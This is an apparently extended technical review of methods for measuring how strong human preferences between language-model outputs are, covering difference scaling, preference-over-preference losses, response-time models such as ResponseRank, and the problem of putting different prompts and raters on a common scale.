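*Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* lists low mental effort and a small number of trials among the advantages of MLDS for images. Haghiri and colleagues mention reports that observers find visual triads quick and intuitive. Much of this advantage disappears with texts, because a reader can't take in four answers at a glance.

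Suppose a researcher has eight answers of 300 words each, and people read at 240 words a minute, so each answer takes 75 seconds to read. The table shows how long one person would need to judge every combination once if they reread each text every time and took no time to think.

| Task | Judgments | Answers per judgment | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 2 | 70 minutes |
| All triads | 56 | 3 | 210 minutes |
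| All non-overlapping quadruples | 70 | 4 | 350 minutes |

That is the time for a single prompt. By comparison, the observer in the scatterplot experiment judged 330 quadruples in 10 to 12 minutes.

Paid readers may spend even less time than this. The people who judged arguments for Bamberger and colleagues took an average of 13.5 minutes to finish a survey of twelve pairs, or about 67 seconds per pair. Arguments that the researchers generated on the same topic were roughly 900 characters long, or about 150 words. Reading two of them at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds, so many participants probably read faster or skimmed.

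In practice, nobody would reread the same answer 35 times. Reading all eight answers once takes 10 minutes. If the reader could then judge each quadruple in 20 seconds by glancing back at the texts, all 70 would take about 23 minutes more. That would make quadruples practical for a patient volunteer, but it relies on the kind of memory that stops judgments from being independent.

Graded comparisons require less reading than quadruples. Research on emotions suggests that researchers could leave out half of the 28 pairs, which would cut the reading time to 35 minutes even if readers reread the texts in full for each pair. Researchers could then use quadruples only for a few cases where the graded labels leave doubt about which difference is larger. They could also shorten the texts or show only the passages that differ, but readers would then miss faults in how the whole answer fits together.

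### Choosing the pair with the longest answer

Tired readers are likely to look for shortcuts. Just as some observers chose the pair with the most slanted surface, a reader could choose the pair containing the longest answer, or the answer with the most headings and bullet points.

In all five quadruples from the MLDS example, the pair containing the best answer also has the larger difference. If better answers are longer, someone who always chooses the pair with the longest answer will agree with the true scale every time without judging any differences, so this shortcut would be easy to miss.

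The six-point condition wouldn't expose readers who judge by length either. Suppose a reader chooses b–c over b′–c′ because c is longer than c′. When the reader compares the whole steps, a–c and a′–c′, they will again choose the one with c. These choices meet the condition but measure only length.

To catch the shortcut, researchers need quadruples in which the longest answer is in the pair with the smaller difference. For example, one pair could hold two long answers that are almost equally good, and the other a short correct answer and a short dangerous one. If half of the quadruples are like this, someone who follows the length rule will be right only half of the time. Researchers can also add harmless filler to one answer and show the original and padded versions to different readers. Filler may make an answer slightly worse, but it shouldn't make readers much more likely to choose the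 pair that contains it.

Researchers should also check how well length alone predicts a reader's judgments. In the project on persuasive arguments, length explained more than half of the variation in an AI judge's scores on several topics, so Bamberger and colleagues compared ways of generating arguments by pairing arguments whose lengths differed by no more than five characters. If length predicts a reader's held-out quadruple judgments as well as the fitted scale does, the scale gives no evidence that the reader was comparing quality.

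Ordinary attention checks are much weaker. Bamberger and colleagues included two pairs in which one argument was deliberately poor, and 94% of participants passed both. A participant who always picks the longer argument could pass such a check if the better argument is also longer.

Qiu and colleagues used a more informative design. They included some pairs with the same output twice, to check attention, and three pairs with quite different content that they edited to share headings, bullet points, emphasis and standard opening and closing phrases. People rated these three pairs lower than comparable ordinary pairs for similarity of meaning, but the same or slightly higher for overall similarity. Formatting may therefore have influenced the overall ratings, though three pairs are too few to be sure. A preference study could similarly give a good and a bad answer identical formatting, and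 give two equally good answers very different formatting.

### Triads with model-written stories

Human studies that use triads of model outputs are rare, and no published study seems to have fitted a difference scale to people's quadruple judgments of output quality. In the closest example, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026), readers saw a reference story and two others written from the same prompt, and said which of the two had a plot closer to the reference. People wrote some of the stories, and six language models wrote the others.

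Two readers judged each of 100 triads and agreed on 86 of them. When a model had written the reference, readers nearly always found a story from another model closer to it than a story by a person. They agreed on only about 75% of the 36 triads where the two candidates came from different models and the reference came from a person or a third model.

The study shows that people can make fairly reliable triad judgments about short stories, but not that they can do the same for quality, since a brilliant story and a dull one can share a plot. The researchers also did not use the triads to place the stories on a scale.

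The time needed for human reading soon became a problem. A comparison of four sources needed 2,112 triads, and one of all ten models and human writers needed 53,240. At about 250 words a story, one person would need 110 hours to read the smaller set once. Thennal and Hatzel therefore turned to automated judges, which agreed with the human answers 77% to 82% of the time. These judges generally did worse on the triads on which human readers disagreed. Those triads are the most useful for difference scaling, because unanimous judgments barely help to measure distance.

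## Training reward models on which preference is stronger

Two annotators who disagree about what counts as "much better" may still agree about which of two preferences is stronger. In 2025, two research groups proposed training reward models on these comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues suggest asking annotators directly which preference is stronger, while Kaufmann and colleagues infer it from signs such as how quickly someone chose.

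### Preference-over-preference labels

A preference-over-preference label records which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose annotators have already said that they prefer output E to D and output B to A. A labeller sees both pairs, with the preferred output marked in each, and chooses the pair with the stronger preference. This is a quadruple judgment, except that the two pairs can come from different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues took the idea from MACBETH, which also builds a scale from judgments of differences.

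Let g be the gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected output of a pair. For each label, the loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(g_{\text{stronger}} - g_{\text{weaker}})}\right)$$

This is the margin loss from Llama 2, but the margin is the weaker preference's current gap instead of a number chosen by hand.

Suppose the preference for E over D is labeled as stronger than the preference for B over A, and the reward model currently gives both pairs a gap of 1. The loss is 0.69. Widening the gap between E and D to 3 lowers the loss to 0.13. Scoring A above B by 1 would lower it by the same amount, but would reverse the annotators' stated preference. Chittepu and colleagues prevent this by stopping the gradient through the weaker gap, so training treats that gap as a fixed number and adjusts only the stronger one.

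They apply the loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), where the scores come from the language model itself. An output's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. These scores have no upper limit, and the loss could fluctuate wildly or explode during training. The researchers therefore clip the margin to between 0 and 10, and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model. If the model scores the rejected output above the preferred one in the weaker preference, the margin is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one.

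### How the loss differs from MLDS

Without the stopped gradient and the clipping, this loss would be the negative logarithm of the MLDS likelihood for one judgment, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Both methods require knowing the direction of each difference beforehand. In MLDS the experimenter knows the order of all the stimuli, while here an annotator has already said which output in each pair is better. Needing only these pairwise judgments is an advantage with texts, because nobody has to order a whole set of outputs.

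MLDS estimates a separate scale value for each of about ten stimuli, each of which appears in many judgments. In preference-over-preference training, an output may appear in only a few labels, and a neural network calculates its score from the text. The gap between two outputs' scores therefore depends partly on what the network has learned from other pairs.

MLDS also estimates how noisy the judgments are, but the preference-over-preference loss has no term for noise, so it treats a careless labeller's answers the same as a careful one's.

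Stopping the gradient also has a drawback, because a label can then only widen the stronger gap. If the model has greatly overestimated a weak preference, no label directly corrects it. In MLDS, by contrast, a judgment that one difference is larger can shrink the estimate of the other.

Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether the labels fit a scale, and their data would not have allowed the usual test. That test, the six-point condition, requires adjoining differences, such as those from output A to B and from B to C, but their dataset has only one pair of outputs per prompt.

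### Two ways of choosing what to compare

A dataset of 60,000 preferences contains about 1.8 billion pairs of preferences, so the researchers use only a small sample. By default, they collect twice as many labels as there are preferences.

In iterative sampling, each preference appears with two weaker ones. Every preference therefore gets equal weight, but collecting the labels from people could be slow. For a preference that is stronger than only 10% of the others, an annotator would need to answer about 20 questions to find two weaker ones.

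In random sampling, the researchers pair preferences at random and label each pair once. Each preference then appears in about four labels. A preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in 3.6 of its labels on average, and a preference stronger than 10% is the stronger one in only 0.4. About a quarter of all preferences are never the stronger one, so the loss never trains on them directly. Random sampling therefore partly ignores weak preferences. Chittepu and colleagues compare it to the scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight.

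### Results with labels from dataset scores

The researchers took their preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models scored the outputs. They called a preference stronger if the scores of its two outputs differed more. The table shows their results for a language model with 3 billion parameters. The correlation is between the model's gaps and the score differences on held-out pairs. The win rate is against plain DPO, as judged by a separate reward model.

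| Training method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5% | – |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Scaled loss | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Preference over preference, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Preference over preference, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9% | 62.4% |

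Iterative sampling predicted which output was better far more accurately than the other methods. Random sampling had the highest correlation and win rate, although its lead in win rate over the score-difference margin was within the statistical uncertainty. Even its correlation was only 0.36, which means that the model's reward gaps accounted for about 13% of the variation in the score differences. Chittepu and colleagues explain the trade-off by showing that iterative sampling got more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong.

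These gains can't come from extra information about strength, because the researchers calculated the labels from the score differences. Both versions still beat the score-difference margin on at least one measure, so their advantage must come from the form of the loss or the choice of pairs.

Their noise tests support the same conclusion. In one, they reversed each label with a probability of up to one half, at which point the labels carry no information about which preference is stronger. The accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly as they added noise. In another, they reversed labels more often when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise level, a label comparing score differences of 1 and 3 would be right only 53% of the time, but accuracy was 84.3%, up from 80.6% at the lowest noise level.

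Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust and that noise helps prevent overfitting. But if iterative sampling is just as accurate with nearly random labels, its accuracy probably doesn't come from the labels. The evidence for random sampling is mixed. Its correlations and win rate fell in the first noise test, as expected if the labels matter, but its win rate rose from 56% to 59% in the second.

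### Labels from GPT-4.1-mini

In a more realistic test, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1-mini label pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. They told it that a preference is stronger when the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs is larger, and that it should not be swayed by length or by which pair came first. They also let it answer that it couldn't tell, and discarded those cases.

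They used only random sampling here. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63.0%, compared with 62.8% for plain DPO and 64.0% for the scaled loss. The scaled loss also had a slightly higher correlation with the score differences. All the methods scored between 73% and 74% on RewardBench. The only clear advantage was in win rate, 62.2% against 56.9% for the score-difference margin. The judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and its judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of a sample of prompts.

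None of the labels in either experiment came from people. This is a serious gap because Chittepu and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that comparing two preferences is more natural for annotators than giving scores. They may be right, but each label requires someone to read two prompts and four outputs. At the reading speed assumed earlier, four outputs of 300 words take five minutes. Human labels would also be noisy, as the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest.

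### Why quick choices suggest strong preferences

Response times could provide information about how strong a preference is without giving annotators more to read. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even researchers who never planned to study response times can usually calculate them from time stamps they already have.

Psychologists explain the link between how fast people choose and how strong their preference is with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing two outputs gathers evidence a little at a time. The running total starts at zero and fluctuates at random, but on average it moves towards the better output at a rate v, which is the difference in value between the two. The person chooses the better output if the total reaches b first and the worse one if it reaches −b first. A more cautious person has a larger b.

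The probability of choosing the better output is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}$$

When b is one half, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The model also predicts the average response time, T. The total ends at b with probability p and at −b otherwise, so on average it ends at b(2p − 1). It moves by v per unit of time, so its average end point is also vT. Setting these equal gives

$$T = \frac{b(2p - 1)}{v}$$

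The table applies both formulas to the five answers with b = 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Pair | Difference | Chooses the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| A–B | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| A–D | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| A–E | 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Choosing between A and E takes half as long as choosing between A and D, so response times, unlike fifty votes, can show that E is further from A than D is. With fifty timings of each pair, the average times would differ by almost six standard errors. If the model is right, response times are most useful where votes stop being informative.

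### What else affects response time

People differ in how cautious they are. Someone with b = 2 takes 0.67 on average to choose between A and D, while someone with b = 1 takes 0.76 to choose between A and B. The two times are similar, although the preference between A and D is three times as strong as the one between A and B.

The model also describes only the time spent deciding, and with texts most of the time goes on reading. Two 300-word outputs take about two and a half minutes to read. If reading time varies by even 10% from one pair to the next, that 15-second variation could easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time.

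Kaufmann and colleagues list other influences, including fatigue, boredom, experience and pay. People may also take a long time to choose because they value both options highly and find choosing painful. A very quick answer may mean that the annotator didn't read the outputs.

### ResponseRank

ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, addresses some of these problems by comparing response times only within groups, such as the choices made by one annotator. It uses only the order of those times, not the size of the differences between them. The method therefore requires only that stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices within each group.

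The researchers illustrate it with four comparisons. The table lists them from fastest to slowest, with example gaps that a reward model might assign. The last column is explained below.

| Comparison | Response time | Gap in reward | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 | 0.62 |
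| Anchor | – | 0 | – |

To train on this ranking, ResponseRank uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. The model fills the list from the top. At each step, the chance that a comparison comes next is e raised to its gap, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everything not yet placed. For the first comparison this is

$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7} + e^{1.0} + e^{0.9} + e^{0.5} + e^{0}} = 0.41$$

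Multiplying the four chances gives the probability of the whole ranking, 0.043. If all four gaps were 1, the probability would be 0.021, so training favors gaps that follow the order of the response times. The example puts the two choices that took 1.7 seconds in the same ranking, but in practice the method puts ties in separate rankings.

The anchor is an imaginary comparison with a gap fixed at 0, and it is always ranked last. Without it, subtracting 2 from every gap would leave the probability of the ranking unchanged, even though every gap would be negative and the model would give the wrong output the higher reward every time. With the anchor, a negative gap makes the ranking less likely. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore don't need to stop the gradient. Training can narrow the gap for a weak preference, but the anchor discourages making it negative.

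A ranking of just one comparison and the anchor gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons with and without response times.

### Measuring whether a model has learned distances

Accuracy shows only whether a reward model puts outputs in the right order. To test whether it also learns how far apart they are, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson distance correlation. This is the correlation between the true and predicted distances across many pairs of items, ignoring which item in each pair is better. A value of 1 means that the predicted distances are an increasing linear function of the true ones. Changing the zero or the unit of the scale does not affect the result.

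The researchers say that a value clearly above 0 shows that a model has learned something about distances. The example with five answers suggests that this threshold is too low. The table gives the correlation across the ten pairs of answers for four sets of predictions.

| Predicted values for A to E | Pearson distance correlation |
|---|---|
| True values: 0, 1, 1.5, 3, 6 | 1 |
| True values reversed: 0, −1, −1.5, −3, −6 | 1 |
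| Evenly spaced: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 |
| True values squared: 0, 1, 2.25, 9, 36 | 0.94 |

Reversing every preference leaves the correlation at 1, so the researchers recommend reporting accuracy beside it. Spacing the answers evenly requires knowing only their order, yet it gives a correlation of 0.80. Squaring the values gives 0.94, although it badly distorts the ratios between differences. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that these ratios are right. It is more useful for comparing two models on the same data.

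The measure also requires the true values, which nobody has for real outputs. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting scores from a Bradley-Terry model trained on a whole dataset when testing models trained on smaller parts of it. But those scores have all the weaknesses of distances inferred from votes.

### Tests on simulated choices

The researchers first tested ResponseRank on simulated annotators whose true values they knew. Each run had 50 training comparisons, which they divided among five groups that worked at different speeds. The table shows the averages over 100 runs.

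| Simulated annotators | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, times depend only on strength | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Errors and random variation in times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and distance correlation using 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times cut its distance correlation to between 0.23 and 0.27, so the times were providing the information about preference strength.

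Grouping was essential to ResponseRank. When it ranked all the choices together despite the differences in speed, it did worse than Bradley-Terry, with distance correlations of 0.33 to 0.42. A rival method that assumed an exact formula for response times did slightly better than ResponseRank when everyone worked at the same speed and the formula was correct, but much worse when speeds varied.

The improvement was smallest with the drift-diffusion model. This is the most realistic of the three models, but even its simulated annotators did not read any texts.

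### Tests on language model outputs

For real outputs, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took. The researchers trained reward models on one person's choice per pair and ranked the comparisons by one of three signs of preference strength. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

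| Sign of strength | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four people | 55.6% |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Ordering by response time worked no better than a random order. The researchers suggest this is because the recorded time includes other work, such as rating the outputs on several qualities and explaining the choice. Annotators also took longer on longer texts, with a typical correlation of 0.47 between time and length for a single annotator. Response time correlated only weakly with agreement (−0.08), and even more weakly among texts of similar length (−0.05).

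Agreement worked best. The measure adds up the votes, subtracting those for the other output and counting slight preferences as half, then divides by four. If three people clearly prefer an output and one slightly prefers the other, agreement is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.63. ResponseRank used this measure to match the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four people per pair, so the smaller dataset needs 2.8 times as many judgments. The extra judgments alone don't explain the improvement, since Bradley-Terry improved by only half a point when given the same agreement scores as soft labels. Agreement can still mislead when readers are divided, as with the joke about religion.

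The result for stated strength is the most relevant to preference-over-preference labels. When an annotator called one preference clear and another slight, the researchers could rank the first as stronger. Training on these rankings raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, which limited how much the method could learn. With only two categories, the test was also crude. Still, it seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a reward model on human comparisons of preference strength.

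RewardBench 2 doesn't measure how much better people find one output than another, so the experiment can't show whether the gaps ResponseRank learned match the strength of people's preferences.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models for three simulated robots and a simulated car, then used them to train the controllers. They took the strength of each preference from the simulator's true rewards. The final reward was higher with ResponseRank than with Bradley-Terry in three of the four tasks. For the car, it was 12.1 against 11.6. With only five runs per task, all the confidence intervals overlapped, and the researchers describe the experiments as small. When they added noise to the rewards, ResponseRank usually did worse on the fourth task, a walking robot. These results suggest that accurate information about strength may help train better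 behavior, but they don't show that people can provide it.

### Later work with response times

Two teams have since used response times to deal with disagreement between people. In the earlier example, 90% of people slightly prefer an output and the other 10% find it offensive, so it wins the vote although the average preference is against it. Under the drift-diffusion model with b at one half, the offended minority would choose about five times as fast as the majority, and their speed would show how strongly they feel.

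In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and their response times are enough to recover the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. They weight each choice according to its response time, then average the weighted choices. For a quick choice that took time t, the weight is roughly b/t − 1/b, so halving the time more than doubles the weight. The parameter b is also estimated from the response times.

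The proof assumes that all annotators are equally cautious, and the researchers acknowledge that real ones may not be. The weights also make the method vulnerable to annotators who don't read the texts, because someone who clicks at once would appear to have an extremely strong preference.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Their target was the average of the preferences they had estimated for each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.994 for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry was already so close to the target that the test provides little evidence about cases where people disagree strongly. The researchers note that standard datasets of preferences between outputs don't yet record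 response times, and urge developers to record them.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a reward model must adjust to a new kind of person from a few examples of their choices. It proves that choices alone are not always enough to do this, but that choices and response times together are enough if people follow the drift-diffusion model. This is because the formula for T rearranges to v = b(2p − 1)/T, so dividing the average choice by the average time gives the difference in value, up to the constant b. An earlier paper, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), also trains on choices and times under a version of this model, but assumes that everyone has the same reward function.

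### Adding the missing noise term

Other work from 2026 returns to strengths that people state, and tries to estimate the noise that the preference-over-preference loss leaves out. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise level, q, because people may be less consistent about an unclear request. In their main version, the loss for a pair with gap g and margin m is

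$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(g - m)/q}\right)$$

The margin is the reward gap that the pair should exceed, and it comes from the annotator's label, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". A larger q makes the loss less sensitive when the pair's reward gap falls short of the margin, but it doesn't change the margin.

As in Thurstonian scaling, choices alone can't separate the gap from the noise, but Khorasani and colleagues prove when known margins can. Suppose a prompt has three outputs, and the margins are 1 for X over Y and 1 for Y over Z. If the margin for X over Z is 2, the noise remains undetermined, because the margins add up and a change in the rewards can offset them. If it is 3, the margins don't add up, so combining the three comparisons cancels the unknown rewards and leaves q. The better stated strengths fit an interval scale, the less they help determine the noise, which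 is awkward for anyone who hopes they form one.

Most prompts in their data have only one pair of outputs, so the researchers can't estimate q for each prompt. Instead, they train a small network to predict q from the prompt, keep q between 0.5 and 2, and hold it fixed during the final training. They warn that q may reflect errors in their models as well as uncertainty among annotators.

They trained on human strength labels from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and its successor. On the successor dataset, their best version beat plain DPO on 68.0% of one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% of another 800, with a reward model as the judge. That version also adjusts scores for output length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the strength labels or the noise term.

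## Comparing strength across prompts and across people

A developer choosing between two models has to combine preference strengths from thousands of prompts judged by many people. Each person's difference scale for each prompt has an arbitrary zero and unit, so adding values from different scales gives a meaningless total.

### How rescaling can change the winner

Suppose Nina judges answers to a medical question and Tom judges limericks. Each reads several outputs, including one from model P and one from model Q. Imagine that we could see their preferences in a common unit. Nina's values for the outputs range from 0 to 10, while Tom's range only from 0 to 2 because he finds all the limericks fairly similar. The table shows the values of the two models' outputs in the common unit and after a researcher rescales each reader's values to run from 0 to 1.

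| Model | Nina | Tom | Total | Nina, rescaled | Tom, rescaled | Total, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Q | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

In the common unit, P is better by 2. After rescaling, which is the usual practice with MLDS, Q is better by 0.2. Rescaling makes Tom's differences count five times as much relative to Nina's. The same thing could happen if Nina judged both prompts and a researcher fitted a separate scale to each.

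The rescaled result also depends on outputs that neither model wrote. If Tom had also read a limerick that Tom valued at −3, Tom's values would span 5 units instead of 2, and P would win 1.5 to 1.4.

The arbitrary zero is less of a problem. Adding 5 to all of Tom's values raises both models' totals by 5 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this. Let r(x, y) be the value of output y to prompt x, and suppose a model's value is the sum of the values of its outputs. Two sets of values, r₁ and r₂, then rank every possible model in the same order exactly when

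$$r_1(x, y) = a\,r_2(x, y) + b(x)$$

Here b(x) can vary by prompt, but a must be the same positive number for all prompts. All prompts must therefore share a unit, though each can have its own zero.

The economist John Harsanyi (2008) makes the same point about people in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Adding up different people's utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero. Some other goals, such as helping whichever reader is worst off, do require a common zero, because a developer would have to compare how well off readers are and not only how much each one gains.

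### Comparing differences in unrelated pictures

Image researchers have the same problem when they scale several pictures separately. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* addresses this by adding quadruple judgments that compare the difference between two versions of one picture with the difference between two versions of another. A single regression then fits all the judgments, which puts the pictures' scales in the same unit.

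Seven versions of a picture make 21 pairs, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 ways to compare a pair from one picture with a pair from another. With 25 pictures, there are 132,300. The researchers tested ways of choosing among these comparisons with simulated observers, who gave the wrong answer by mistake 5% of the time. The best method refitted the scales after each observer and dropped the 20% of comparisons in which the two differences were most unequal. It needed about 40% fewer judgments than the full design for the same accuracy, and it was still the best at an error rate of 20%.

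Comparing only neighbouring versions, such as the step from version 2 to version 3 in both pictures, took more than three times as many judgments as the full design. This is probably because the steps were small. Two steps differed by 0.28 on average while the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so many answers were nearly random.

These results assume that people can compare differences across pictures as consistently as within one picture, because the simulated observers had the same noise in both tasks. Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) tested real people in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, using ordinary votes rather than quadruple judgments. Fifteen people saw pairs of different video clips, compressed to the same data rate, and chose the one with better quality "in terms of compression artifacts". The researchers added these votes to earlier ones between versions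 of the same clip, and compared the resulting scales with ratings from 0 to 100.

Without the votes between different clips, one unit on the fitted scale corresponded to 5.6 to 9.4 rating points, depending on the clip. Including those votes narrowed the range to 6.5 to 8.4 points and reduced the variance across clips from 2.80 to 0.64. Votes between clips also gave narrower confidence intervals than extra votes within clips for 17 of the 20 combinations of clip and data rate. The study used only five clips, but it shows that people can compare unrelated videos when the question names a specific kind of flaw.

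### The same question about two prompts

Compression produces similar flaws in any video, but a wrong dosage and a weak rhyme have little in common. If we ask Nina which is the bigger improvement, from Q's medical answer to P's or from P's limerick to Q's, she could interpret the question in at least two ways. She could compare how far each change moves along the range of answers people might give to that prompt, in which case a limerick that goes from hopeless to superb could be the bigger improvement. Or she could compare how much each change matters to the person who asked, which would usually favor the medical answer.

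A developer choosing between P and Q needs to know how much each change matters. It would be clearer to ask raters, "If you could make only one of these improvements, which would you make?", and to tell them to assume that both prompts are equally common. But this measures how much each improvement matters, not how large the difference feels. The preference-over-preference labels of Chittepu and colleagues, which also compare pairs from different prompts, could be interpreted either way.

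If the question is clear, one person's judgments can put many prompts on a common scale. If Nina considers the medical improvement worth 3 and the limerick improvement worth 1, and the noise is the same as in the earlier quadruple judgments, she will choose the medical one 92% of the time. But these judgments can't link Nina's scale to Tom's, because nobody feels both people's preferences.

### Shared anchors

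Another way to link scales is to give everyone some shared reference points. The Celsius scale originally used two, the freezing and boiling points of water. One fixes the zero, and the second fixes the unit.

Video researchers often use a single anchor. In *Streaming across viewing conditions*, Hammou, Krasula and colleagues (2026) collected 25,762 votes on 16 clips, watched from two distances and at two levels of screen brightness. They scaled each clip and brightness level separately, then gave every undistorted original a score of 10. Two versions are 1 unit apart if people choose one as closer to the original 75% of the time. Comparing scores across clips therefore assumes that a 75% vote represents the same loss of quality in each clip.

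The researchers never asked people to compare a bright screen with a dim one, because people in a pilot study had preferred the bright screen regardless of the distortion. Only the anchor and the assumption about votes link the scores for the two screens. Yet these scores have practical consequences. For one clip, the researchers estimate that a score of 9.5 takes 24 megabits per second on a bright screen seen from nearby, but only 3 on a dim screen seen from further away.

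*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) describes another weakness of using a single anchor. Errors build up along the chain of comparisons, so scores are least certain for badly distorted images, which are far from the original. The paper recommends adding comparisons between different images, or using ratings to link the scales with less work.

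Model outputs have no undistorted original to serve as the zero. A blank reply could serve instead, but scales also need a common unit before they can be added together. Researchers could set the unit by using "the best answer you can imagine" as the other anchor, but that would repeat the mistake of rescaling from 0 to 1, because the best possible limerick would count as much as the best possible medical answer.

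Reisenzein and Junge face the same difficulty with emotions. A neutral picture gives everyone the same zero, the absence of the feeling. To set a common unit, they suggest including an imagined event that would produce a nearly maximal feeling in most people, or labelling the top of a parallel rating scale "extremely". Another possibility is cross-modality matching, in which people match the strength of a feeling to something else, such as the loudness of a tone. They acknowledge that no fully satisfactory common unit exists.

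A better anchor for outputs may be one improvement that every reader judges, such as the correction of a particular wrong dosage. The researcher would set its value to 1 for each reader and express all other improvements as multiples of it. This works if readers care about the correction equally, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose the correction is worth 2 to Nina and 1 to Tom in the common unit. Nina's preference for P then goes from 3 to 1.5 and Tom's preference for Q stays at 1, so P still wins, as it should. But if the correction is worth only 0.5 to Tom, his preference for Q becomes 2, and Q wins. Using several anchors would at least show whether readers disagree about the anchors' relative importance.

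### Why choices within prompts are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum measure the strength of a preference in money. Their argument starts from a proof that choices between outputs to the same prompt can't always identify the best model.

Suppose everyone agrees that model P gives the better medical answer and model Q writes the better limerick. The developer of a health app values the medical improvement at 10 and the limerick improvement at 1, and should choose P. The developer of a poetry app values them at 1 and 10, and should choose Q. Both developers hire annotators to pick the better output for each prompt, and both receive the same data, because the annotators all pick P's medical answer and Q's limerick. An algorithm given this data must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices of this kind would not help, because the two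 datasets would still be identical.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that the data lack comparisons across prompts. This is weaker than Whitfill and Slocum's conclusion that training needs numerical feedback. A single question about which improvement matters more would distinguish the two developers, and people can answer it by ranking the improvements. With more prompts, a developer would also need to know, for example, whether three small improvements outweigh a large one, but difference scaling can estimate that from judgments of order.

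The proof also assumes that each choice depends only on which output is better. Real choices are noisy, so vote shares contain some information about distance. Whitfill and Slocum's example of the typo and the dangerous advice is a good reply. Their weaker argument is that reported strengths should follow a logistic distribution under the Bradley-Terry model, while the real ones have a sharper peak. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in each comparison, and it allows the true differences across thousands of pairs to have any distribution.

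Finally, the framework assumes that an improvement on one prompt is worth the same regardless of how the model does on other prompts. This seems reasonable for limericks but may not hold for safety. If a developer can't release a model that gives any dangerous answers, fixing one of two such answers helps little, while fixing both helps a lot.

### Putting a price on an improvement

To get a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in labelling outputs. The labelers ranked two outputs and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one, though they never actually paid. They reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. For some judgments, the researchers used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead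 of money.

The amounts look sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum print. One labeler gave 6.34 for a full answer to a question about data structures over a response that was only a spreadsheet error code. In the other example, both responses accurately explained the term "nuclear family", and the more formal one was worth only 0.13 more.

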